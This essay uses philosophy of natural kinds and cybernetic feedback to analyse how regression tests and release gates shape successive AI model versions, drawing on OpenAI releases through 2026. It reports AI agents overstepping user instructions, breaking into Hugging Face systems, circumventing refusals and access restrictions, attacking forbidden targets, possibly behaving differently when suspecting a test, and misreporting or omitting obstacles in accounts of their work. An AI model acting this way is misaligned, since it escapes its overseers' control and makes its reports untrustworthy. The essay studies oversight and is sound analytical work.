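# Regression testing and release gating as negative feedback on the behavior of AI model families

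## Model families, and kinds held together by a mechanism

Developers of AI models use regression testing and release gating to check a new model against the one it will replace, and to withhold the new model if it is worse. A *regression* is a way in which the new model is worse than the old one. A *regression test* is a test that the developer repeats on each new version to find out whether something that worked has stopped working. A *release gate* is the set of tests and decisions that a new model must pass before release. Both practices come from software engineering, where rewriting one function can break another that depends on it, and the programmer may find out only by running the old tests again.

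A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. Developers seem to do something similar when they measure a model's traits, compare them with earlier values and act if any have fallen. If the analogy holds, the traits of a line of models should stay close to their earlier values, and someone who studied last year's version would know a good deal about this year's.

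### How one release follows another

A *model family* is a series of models that one developer releases as successive versions of one product line, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Each version is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Developers train these networks in two stages. *Pre-training* usually starts from random parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by further adjusting the same parameters, using example answers to imitate, judgments about which of two answers is better, and exercises whose results a program can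 check. This stage shapes much of what users recognize as a model's character, including its tone, which requests it refuses, and how easily it gives way when a user insists.

A trained model that the developer considers for release is a *candidate*, and the released model that it would replace is its *predecessor*. The candidate does not automatically inherit the predecessor's traits. If the developer pre-trains from scratch, the candidate contains none of the predecessor's parameters, but the training code, the written guidelines on good answers, the people who apply them and much of the data carry over. Sometimes the developer keeps the old base model and repeats only the post-training, so the two versions have far more in common.

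Unintended differences can enter at several points. The random starting values and the order of the training data influence the result, so two runs of the same recipe yield somewhat different models. Developers also change the recipe on purpose, and a change meant to improve one behavior can alter others because the same parameters produce all of them. For example, adding many programming exercises to improve a model's code may also make its essays terser or its refusals rarer. If the people who judge answers slightly prefer the ones that agree with them, post-training on their judgments will tend to make the model flatter users, even if the guidelines discourage flattery.

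Two successive versions might therefore share little more than a name, or they might resemble each other in thousands of ways that nobody has listed.

### Homeostatic property clusters

Philosophers use the term *natural kind* for a grouping whose members resemble each other in many respects for a reason. Samples of gold, for example, agree in colour, density and melting point, so a chemist who has measured one can predict the next. On one view, every natural kind has a strict definition, a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Gold fits this view because it can be defined by its atomic number, but biological species fit it badly. Mallards typically quack and walk on two legs, but a mallard that is mute or has only one leg is still a mallard.

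The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an alternative in a series of papers from 1988 onward. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd 1991) argues that many scientifically important kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind, but no single property has to be present in every member. Investigators have to discover which properties and mechanisms count, and how much.

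Species were Boyd's leading example, and for sexually reproducing species the mechanism he named is interbreeding. Mallards mate with mallards, so genes pass between populations, which helps keep them alike in form, physiology and behaviour. When part of the cluster is missing or a mechanism has stopped working, there may be no fact about whether an individual belongs to the kind. Boyd did not regard this as a defect in the theory, because new species arise through populations intermediate between parent and offspring species, and a definition that neatly sorted every one of them would misdescribe evolution. A model that a developer builds on a new base with new methods but sells under the old name could be a similar borderline case.

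Boyd uses the word "homeostatic" more loosely than physiologists do. In physiology, homeostasis keeps a body's temperature or blood sugar near a constant level by detecting departures and counteracting them. Boyd put the word in quotation marks when he applied it to the mechanisms, and his definition requires only that they cause the properties to occur together. Interbreeding meets that definition, even though nothing in a population of ducks detects when the average bill length departs from a norm and pushes it back.

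Other philosophers have read more into the term. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith, an early adopter of the theory, as saying that the properties in a natural kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other" even when the environment changes. Magnus argues that philosophers' common understanding of the theory differs from Boyd's own. The difference matters for AI models because, on Boyd's definition, release gating could hold a cluster of properties together without resembling a thermostat.

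One biological mechanism in this debate looks much like a release gate. *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) attributes the stability of a species' gene pool over time to a very stringent requirement on any new gene that enters it. Such a requirement can keep the pool much the same by exclusion alone, because variants that fail it disappear without being repaired.

A model family differs from a species in that people make it and name it. Boyd's account allows for kinds that depend partly on human decisions. He expected the definition of "gene" to contain few conventional features and the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary, with legal marriage in New York State somewhere between the two. Membership in a model family is conventional, like the definition of "fish fork", because the developer decides which models carry the name. That decision does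 not determine whether the models also form a cluster with a common cause.

*On Boyd* (Hacking, 1991) welcomed the theory of clusters but resisted extending it to kinds of people. Hacking argued that classifications of people change the individuals they describe, who then force changes in the classification. Boyd's position was that human practices may profoundly affect their objects, as long as they do so through ordinary causes. Hacking found this empty, because even fish forks come about through ordinary causes. For model families, Boyd's point is sufficient for now, because a developer that writes down what its models should be like, and then trains and tests them to that description, changes them through ordinary causes. Hacking's loop still has a counterpart here, since developers can revise both the models and the description.

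### What one version can reveal about the next

Boyd's interest in kinds came from a problem about prediction that he found in John Locke. Suppose every observed sample of a substance has shown a certain power because of its inner structure. This is a reason to expect the same power in the next sample only if there is also reason to think its structure is similar. A category supplies that further reason if it follows a real common cause, but not if people drew it up for convenience. This is why Boyd's clusters support inferences from observed members to unobserved ones.

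Suppose researchers find that version 4 of a model family abandons a correct answer in 30 percent of the conversations in which a user contradicts it. If versions 4 and 5 share only a brand, this figure doesn't help predict how version 5 will behave. But if the developer measures this tendency in every candidate and withholds any that does worse than its predecessor, the researchers have reason to expect that version 5 will give way in no more than about 30 percent of such conversations, allowing for measurement error. The rate could still be much lower.

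Those grounds cover only the tested tendency, and only while the developer keeps running the test and acting on the result. They cover another trait, such as the model's willingness to give medical advice, only if that trait rises and falls with the tested one. A claim that "the family" is stable is therefore too coarse to be useful, and stability has to be inferred separately for each trait.

A close resemblance between versions would not show that the gate produced it. Successive versions are also alike because they share data, methods and a base model, much as ducks are alike because they share ancestry. All of these could count as mechanisms on Boyd's definition, and a developer could have them without ever blocking a candidate.

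*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies the idea of a homeostatic property cluster to individual AI models rather than model families. It treats general intelligence as a cluster of abilities inside a single model, together with whatever keeps those abilities present under stress, and leaves population-level processes in the background. To compute the paper's proposed profile stability index, a tester scores the model in ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, repeats the tests under altered conditions, and correlates each new set of scores with the original. The index is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the average correlation. A value of 1 means the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed the same, and 0.5 means the new pattern is unrelated to the old.

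The same correlation could be calculated between two successive releases instead of two test conditions, but it would miss a uniform decline, which developers care about. If a successor lost ten points in every domain, the correlation would still be perfect, because it compares the shape of the two profiles and ignores their levels. A regression test checks the stability of each trait rather than the stability of the overall pattern.

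### Negative feedback

*Negative feedback* is a process in which a measured departure from a reference value causes a change that reduces the departure. Engineers used it long before anyone had a general theory of it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the general idea grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the difference between a current state and an intended one.

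*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) makes feedback part of a classification of behaviour. It calls feedback negative when the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, as when a torpedo steers by signals from its target. Positive feedback adds to the incoming signal and corrects nothing. The paper also describes behaviour that aims at a goal with no feedback along the way. A frog may strike at a fly so fast that what it sees cannot alter the movement, and still hit the fly. Similarly, a developer with a good recipe might produce a series of similar models with no correction between them.

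Wiener's *Cybernetics* describes a household thermostat. Someone sets a desired temperature. When the house is colder than that, the thermostat opens a damper or increases the flow of fuel oil, and when the house is warmer, it reduces the flow. This example has four parts, each with a plausible counterpart in the release of a model.

| Part | In a thermostat | Possible counterpart in release gating |
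|---|---|---|
| Reference | The temperature setting | The predecessor's score, or a fixed standard |
| Sensor | The thermometer | The tests that the developer runs on the candidate |
| Comparison | Whether the room is above or below the setting | Whether the score falls short of the reference |
| Correction | More or less heat | Withholding the candidate, or training it further |

A loop can fail at any one of these parts while the others work. Wiener began his chapter on feedback with two patients whose muscles were sound. The first lacked a sensor because damage to his spinal cord had cut off signals about the position of his legs, and he had to watch them to walk. The second had an injured cerebellum, the part of the brain that seems to proportion a movement to the error. His corrections were out of proportion, and his hand swung past a cigarette again and again in widening sweeps.

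A feedback loop can also include people. Wiener described a railway signalman whose levers move distant switches and signals. Snow may bend a signal arm or frost may jam a switch, so each one is connected to an indicator in the tower, and the signalman acts on what the indicator shows. A release process can therefore still count as feedback when a committee of employees decides on the release, filling the role that a relay has in a thermostat.

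Wiener also worked out how much steadiness a simple loop provides. Let *A* be the factor by which a motor amplifies its input, and let λ be the factor by which the loop multiplies the output before subtracting it from the input. The whole device then amplifies by

*B* = *A* / (1 + λ*A*).

If *A* changes by a small proportion, perhaps because the load has changed, *B* changes by only 1/(1 + λ*A*) of that proportion. With λ*A* equal to 9, a motor that weakens by 1 percent reduces *B* by about 0.1 percent. In practice, we can recognize negative feedback when the output varies less under repeated disturbances than it would without the loop. A trait that has stayed constant because nothing disturbed it is not evidence of a loop.

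Strong feedback can also do harm. For a device that only delays its input by a fixed time, Wiener put the limit of λ at 1, beyond which the loop oscillates with growing amplitude. Model developers also face delays, since they may discover a fault in one version and remove it only in the next, months later.

Of the four counterparts in the table, only the correction is doubtful. A thermostat changes the temperature of the room it measures, but a developer that withholds a candidate does not change the candidate, so critics can fairly call this selection rather than correction. Selection would count as a mechanism under Boyd's definition, but the 1943 definition requires more. Is release gating, under either definition, a mechanism that holds a model family's traits in place, and if so, which traits?

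## How a candidate is tested, released or blocked

A failed test can keep a trait from changing only if the failure has consequences, and developers can attach different consequences to different tests. In May 2025, days after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The post lists the checks that a candidate went through and identifies those that could stop a release.

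### The stages of review

The review applied to both new versions and updates of an existing model. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name. Each involved new post-training. Staff often tested many minor adjustments separately, then combined them into one candidate and evaluated it. The combined candidate needs its own tests because adjustments that look beneficial individually can have a different effect together.

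*Offline evaluations* are tests that OpenAI runs without live users. They consist of questions and tasks on mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a *proxy* (an indirect measure) for how useful people will find the model.

Employees also spend a lot of time talking to the candidate, in spot checks that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced designers of model behaviour who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. They look for faults that the automated tests miss. Because they rely partly on taste, they may report that something about the answers feels wrong without a score to support the complaint.

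*Safety evaluations* test whether the candidate meets a required standard. In 2025 most of them concerned harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. Others covered questions about suicide or health, where a bad answer could hurt the person asking. OpenAI also tested whether its most capable models could contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It had people inside and outside the company attack these models to find weaknesses, a practice called *red teaming*.

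If the candidate has been through the safety checks and looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The company then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These figures measure what users like, which may differ from what is good for them.

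People at OpenAI then weigh the results and decide whether to release the candidate. The decision is easy if all the results agree, but otherwise it depends on how much authority each check has.

### Blocking and tracked evaluations

A *blocking evaluation* is a test meant to stop a release if the model fails it. A *tracked evaluation* is a test whose result the developer records, but that result alone does not stop a release. In May 2025, OpenAI called only its safety evaluations "blocking". It also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

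No fixed rule determined how much weight the remaining checks carried. Good scores and user ratings counted in a candidate's favour, and expert doubts counted against it. When these conflicted over the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI favoured the user ratings and released it.

OpenAI promised several changes, which the table sets beside the earlier practice.

| Check | Role before May 2025 | What OpenAI promised |
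|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Evidence of usefulness | Broader and deeper tests of behaviour |
| Expert spot checks | Advice that good user ratings could outweigh | More weight, with power to block a launch |
| Safety evaluations, mainly of misuse | Blocking | Still blocking |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Mostly tracked | Treated as blocking concerns |
| A/B tests | Evidence of what users prefer | Better measurements, and no power to override a block |

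OpenAI also said it would start blocking launches over problems with reliability or personality, even if the evidence came from imperfect measurements or expert judgment and user ratings looked good. This was a real change because OpenAI had no exact measure of personality and might otherwise have waited indefinitely for one.

OpenAI promised to treat deception as a blocking concern, but it did not say how much deception would stop a release. It also did not promise that each model would be at least as honest as the one before. A candidate could deceive users somewhat more often than its predecessor and still pass if OpenAI judged the new rate acceptable.

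By September 2026 OpenAI had added an earlier gate. The company publishes a *system card* with each major model, which describes the model's safety tests and usually compares its scores with those of its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new blocking tests of *alignment*, meaning here how far a model acts as its developer intends. A model had to pass these tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's own employees could use it widely.

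In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. Internal use is a concern because a candidate can cause this kind of harm while it is still being tested, and a gate that controls only public release can't prevent it.

OpenAI continued to run other tests whose results did not decide anything by themselves. One simulated a future release by replaying old conversations with the candidate's answers in place of the original ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that system cards and launch decisions relied at that time on a different method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI had already used the simulation to inform some decisions and expected it to play a larger role later.

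### What can follow a failed test

A developer can respond to a bad result by training the candidate further, which changes the model that produced the result. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training.

A developer can instead add a safeguard without changing the model itself, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or an instruction that tells the model to be careful. OpenAI has used both instructions and training to address the same fault, in which its programming agents sometimes overwrote users' work. It relied on extra instructions for earlier models, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the GPT-5.6 models to be cautious instead. The largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 at avoiding overwriting, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required them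 to complete the task correctly.

If a filter catches every dangerous answer, users may notice no change between versions even though the model itself has become worse. Someone using the model without the filter would notice the change. OpenAI runs its tests of forbidden content without these outer safeguards to judge the model's own behaviour.

A third option is to release a model but restrict access to some of its abilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. It planned to release the model generally but limit its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to a wider group working on defence. It also set the model to refuse more requests from accounts that seemed risky.

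OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back larger training runs for future versions until it had set higher security standards for them. It restarted the biggest of these runs on August 28. A delay affects a model's traits only if the developer uses the time to change something, as OpenAI did here.

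Cancellation is the most drastic response, since users never receive the candidate at all.

A developer may also leave the model and its release unchanged because it concludes that the test was wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its rules allow such translations. If that explanation is right, retraining the model to raise its score would have made it refuse legitimate work.

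The developer may instead accept that the regression is real but small enough to tolerate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that it would produce 40 percent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5. That was a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, or about 20 more in every 100,000. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar. It also forecast that forbidden responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. Both changes were statistically significant by OpenAI's test, and neither altered the decision to release.

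### Releases that went ahead despite a regression

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a clearer case because the regression concerned how far the model could be trusted to do only what users asked. Before the release, OpenAI took records of its employees' programming sessions with earlier models and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each produce the final turn. An automated monitor then sorted any misbehaviour into categories and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

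OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the new model as "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessor in several categories. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. It also ignored limits users had set on code changes and acted when they had only asked a question. In its June account of the simulation method, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that GPT-5.5 had been more misaligned "in most categories".

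OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing GPT-5.5 anyway. Nearly all the additional misbehaviour was low in severity. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither reached severity 4. GPT-5.5 was better than earlier versions at avoiding accidental destruction of users' data. On a test made from conversations in which users had reported factual errors, its individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct. It performed about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking on the difficult prompts that OpenAI used for launch decisions.

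OpenAI also cautioned that the programming results were more informative about risk inside the company than about risk to the public, because employees use the model differently from the public. The blogger thezvi suggested in *GPT 5.5* that the model's greater readiness to act might explain the result, but still considered it backsliding.

These arguments may well justify the release, but they do not make the trait more stable. OpenAI had a measurement showing that its new model overstepped more often than the old one, knew roughly what the overstepping consisted of, and published the finding, but it still released the model to users. A measured regression helps to stabilize a trait only if it changes what the developer does with the candidate.

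It could still have had a delayed effect, because OpenAI could aim the next round of training at the faults it knew had become more common. The next release shows little sign that this happened in time. In OpenAI's tests of programming agents, GPT-5.6 overstepped what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by doing things nobody had requested, although this remained rare. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The company's own tests had now found the same kind of behaviour becoming more common in two consecutive releases, and it had blocked neither.

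GPT-5.6 was also more willing to produce gore. On a test of difficult examples, where a higher score means fewer violations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.600 and 0.585, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore. It released them to adults with this change, and noted that ChatGPT applies extra restrictions on gore to users who seem to be under 18.

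### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of test

The direction reversed with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and supported this with a new set of tests. In one test, a second model had just refused permission for an action, and the candidate had to respect the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. In another, the candidate encountered a warning or an access restriction in a workplace program. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it 64 percent of the time, and Astra did so 19 percent of the time.

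OpenAI based a third test on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave the models very hard hacking problems and left an easier target, which they were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 percent of attempts, while Astra mounted none.

A gate that compared Astra with its predecessor on these results would not have rejected it. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model with additional monitoring.

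Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave contrary evidence about alignment. The institute examined Astra before its public release using simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of the simulations. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested on a smaller set. In some runs, Astra attacked targets after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

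The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI's normal safeguards were off, and the institute acknowledged that Astra might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could complete more attacks even if both models were equally inclined to try. But a more cautious model would not have attacked forbidden targets at all, however skilled it was.

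OpenAI and the institute both tested whether models stay within authorized limits, but their results ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A developer that blocks any candidate with a worse score would have released Astra based on OpenAI's results and withheld it based on the institute's. The choice of blocking tests can therefore decide whether a candidate is released before anyone has looked at it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

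### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work. In some tests, the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

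Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This was a regression in the strict sense, though the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 was also better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This improvement probably made the decision harder. An agent that works harder to finish will meet more obstacles, and it may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. Jain said that it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint. If rewarding persistence also encourages a model to get around limits,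 developers should expect restraint to weaken unless something else protects it.

In this case the gate did protect it, at least in the models that the public could use. OpenAI withheld this model but released GPT-5.5, although both took actions that users had not authorized and did so more than their predecessors.

Several explanations are possible. The regression in GPT-6.1 may have been larger or more serious, though the reports contain no figures that would settle this. Its faults appeared in safety evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release, whereas the warning about GPT-5.5 came mainly from a simulation that carried less weight. By September, OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face incident and had just paused some work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, so it had more reason to be careful and appearing careless would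 have done it more harm.

Only the second explanation involves a difference in the tests. If the third is correct, the same score could lead to a release in April and a cancellation in September. Outsiders trying to predict the next model would then need to know the decision-makers' state of mind as well as the scores.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. The company compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra because GPT-6.1 had never been released to the public. The cancellation thus prevented a worse model from becoming the baseline for the next one.

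However, GPT-6.2 did not fully reverse the decline. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, according to which GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, but two months later the company released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in a closely related respect.

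This is consistent with a gate that had become more lenient, but also with a working one, since GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6. Nobody outside the company can tell which without GPT-6.1's scores. Either way, shelving a model limited how far honesty could fall but did not return it to its earlier level.

The tests of GPT-6.2 also showed regressions in resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI accepted another regression found in the same review, but it responded to these by making both models refuse more high-risk requests, which thezvi thought had partly solved the problem.

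### How thresholds change

OpenAI sets its own thresholds, decides whether a candidate has met them, and revises them when it sees fit. In September 2026, it reported that it had raised its alignment thresholds and training standards after the Hugging Face incident. A candidate with GPT-5.5's tendency to overstep might not meet the new thresholds, but OpenAI has not published figures that would allow a direct comparison.

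Some thresholds were not meant to stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

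Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The company had already spent several weeks on stronger safeguards when it announced the finding on September 1, and it published the system card for the release two days later. Under this policy, OpenAI must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. The threshold does not limit hacking skill, which can keep growing from one version to the next as long as OpenAI judges that the safeguards have kept up.

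Thresholds also change when developers replace the tests. Recent models scored nearly perfectly on OpenAI's older tests of forbidden content, so those tests could no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI replaced them with difficult examples from real use, many of which its existing models had handled badly. It also introduced a harder jailbreak test shortly before GPT-5.4. With GPT-6 Astra, it dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the model in material it reads.

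Harder tests give a better picture of current weaknesses. But if a developer retires easier tests once models reliably pass them, it might not notice when a later model loses an ability that all its predecessors had shown. A developer can avoid this by running the easy tests alongside the harder ones, and OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks for this purpose.

Changing the categories can have similar effects. In April 2026 OpenAI reported separate scores for GPT-5.5 on hate and harassment, 0.868 and 0.822. By July it had merged the two into a single category called hate, where GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. Beside that score, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.943 from the old hate category. GPT-5.5 therefore scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking on hate in the April card but higher in the July card. OpenAI warned in July that policies, grading methods and data change over time, and that scores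 missing from the new table were generally not comparable with those in it.

A predecessor's score can change from one system card to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 on a test of responses about self-harm in its own system card, published in April. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, OpenAI reported a score of 0.917 for GPT-5.5 on the test of the same name. It explained that its comparisons used recent versions of older models and that values could vary slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.945, which is an improvement on GPT-5.5's July score but a regression from its April score.

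## Whether release gating is negative feedback or only selection

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users stayed on GPT-6 Astra. The decision kept a worse model from the public but did not improve that model. Whether a release gate counts as negative feedback or only as selection depends on what the developer does after a candidate fails.

### Rejecting a candidate and correcting it

Suppose a model scored 80 on an honesty test and its candidate successor scores 72. The developer has a reference value, a measurement and a comparison, which are three of the four parts of a feedback loop. The fourth part, correction, depends on what the developer does next.

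The simplest response is to discard the candidate and keep the predecessor in service. The model that people use still scores 80 because its parameters have not changed. The gate can block a worse model but cannot improve one. The candidate's shortfall of 8 points has not become smaller, so this is not negative feedback.

The gate also has no departure to reduce if the regulated system is the product, meaning whichever model currently answers users, because the gate acts before the product has changed. Releasing the candidate would have lowered the product's score from 80 to 72, and the gate prevented that drop. Withdrawing a model after its release fits the definition of negative feedback better, because the developer then finds a fault in the product and removes it by restoring the old version.

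The developer could also train more candidates from the same recipe until one passes. This is selection among candidates, and it works only if they vary enough. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 4. A score of 80 is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3 percent of candidates will reach it, and the developer would need 44 attempts on average. If a change in the recipe has lowered the scores of all candidates, selection will usually lead to no release.

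A third response is for staff to examine the dishonest answers, train the model further on examples that address them, and test it again. If each round halves the shortfall, it falls from 8 points to 4, then 2, then 1. This is negative feedback in the full sense, because the size and direction of the error determine the change. It can work even when nobody knows why honesty fell, as long as the training raises it.

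Someone who sees only the released models cannot easily distinguish these policies, because the score does not fall under any of them. A policy of correcting candidates can last longer than one of only rejecting them, because the developer can keep the standard and still release new versions. A developer that only rejects candidates keeps honesty steady by releasing nothing new, and the longer this continues, the more reason it has to relax the standard.

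### A three-part test for each trait

A trait is under negative feedback only if the developer measures it and compares the result with a reference value, and a discrepancy causes a change that reduces the discrepancy. Developers respond differently to different failures, so each trait has to be assessed separately.

The tendency of OpenAI's models to attack forbidden targets met these conditions in the summer of 2026. In the test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in more than half of its attempts. No such attack was acceptable, so the reference value was effectively zero. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training, and GPT-6 Astra made no attacks. Other differences between the two models may have contributed. Contrary results from the UK's AI Security Institute also suggest that the correction may not have extended beyond the situations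 OpenAI tested.

The measurement step failed for personality in May 2025 because OpenAI had no exact measure of it. A candidate could be slightly colder or more flattering than its predecessor without any score changing. If the next candidate moved a little further in the same direction, the expert testers might again find the difference too small to mention.

OpenAI tested for deception but did not publicly name a rate that would stop a release, so there seems to be no limit to compare the measured rate against. If the rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, staff would have no agreed point at which they had to act. OpenAI may have set a limit internally, in which case deception would pass this part of the test.

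OpenAI failed to correct the tendency of its programming agents to overstep their instructions. The company knew that this behavior had become more common in GPT-5.5, but it became even more common in GPT-5.6.

The change also has to reduce the discrepancy itself. OpenAI's safeguards against GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill limited what people could do with the model but did not return the skill to an earlier level.

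### Stabilizing selection

In *stabilizing selection*, a form of natural selection, individuals near the middle of a trait's range leave more offspring than those at the extremes, which keeps the average roughly constant. *Disruptive selection* favours the extremes and can split a population in two. Boyd counted "common selective factors" among the mechanisms that hold a species together, and Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, takes this to mean the removal of organisms whose traits fall outside an adaptive range. A release gate similarly removes candidates whose scores fall outside the tolerance.

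Slater doubts that most of the processes on Boyd's list are homeostatic mechanisms, because many of them can also make the members of a kind less alike. He considers stabilizing selection the only decent candidate, but philosophers dispute whether even that is a mechanism. Some hold that natural selection is a statistical property of populations and causes nothing, which would rule it out. Others accept that it is a cause but argue that it does not fit the main definitions of a mechanism. These doubts are weaker for a release gate, because identifiable people run particular tests and decide whether to release the model.

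Stabilizing selection can also do something that a simple veto cannot, which is to bring a displaced average back. Let *m* be a population's average for some trait, *V* the variance of the trait, and θ the value at which survival is most likely. Suppose that the trait follows a bell curve, and that the chance of survival falls away from θ along another bell curve with variance *W*. The average among the survivors is then

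*m* + [*V* / (*V* + *W*)] (θ − *m*).

The survivors are on average closer to θ than the population was, and their offspring inherit part of this shift. If *V*/(*V* + *W*) is 0.2 and the offspring inherit half of the shift, the average's distance from θ shrinks by a tenth each generation. Because the average moves back in proportion to that distance, selection works much like negative feedback at the level of the population, even though no individual organism changes and no separate part measures the average.

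Selection requires a supply of variants and later generations that inherit from the survivors. A developer that trains one candidate for each release has no population to select from. If it discards that candidate and starts again from the same recipe, the next attempt inherits nothing from the decision.

Selection on parts of the recipe comes closer to negative feedback. When staff test adjustments separately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, they can drop the ones that do badly and may keep the ones that do well in the recipe for later models. Over several releases, this could bring a trait back towards its earlier value even if nobody tried to correct it.

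The resemblance to stabilizing selection also depends on which departures the developer rejects, because stabilizing selection works against both extremes. A *one-sided gate*, which rejects only falls in a score, is more like *directional selection*, which favors one end of the range. Such a gate can protect a model's programming skill from decline but cannot hold it constant.

Selection among candidates should therefore have the same status as stabilizing selection when there are several variants and later models inherit from the ones that passed. A single veto is a weaker mechanism, but it still meets Boyd's definition, since the released models have certain traits together partly because the developer withheld a model that lacked one of them.

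### Why a cluster needs more than stable traits

A developer might keep honesty steady with one test and programming skill steady with another. Both traits would then be stable, but a cluster also requires a connection between them. Slater calls this connection *cliquish stability* and illustrates it with a group of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be there. Similarly, the properties in a cluster are cliquishly stable if an individual that has some of them is likely to have the rest.

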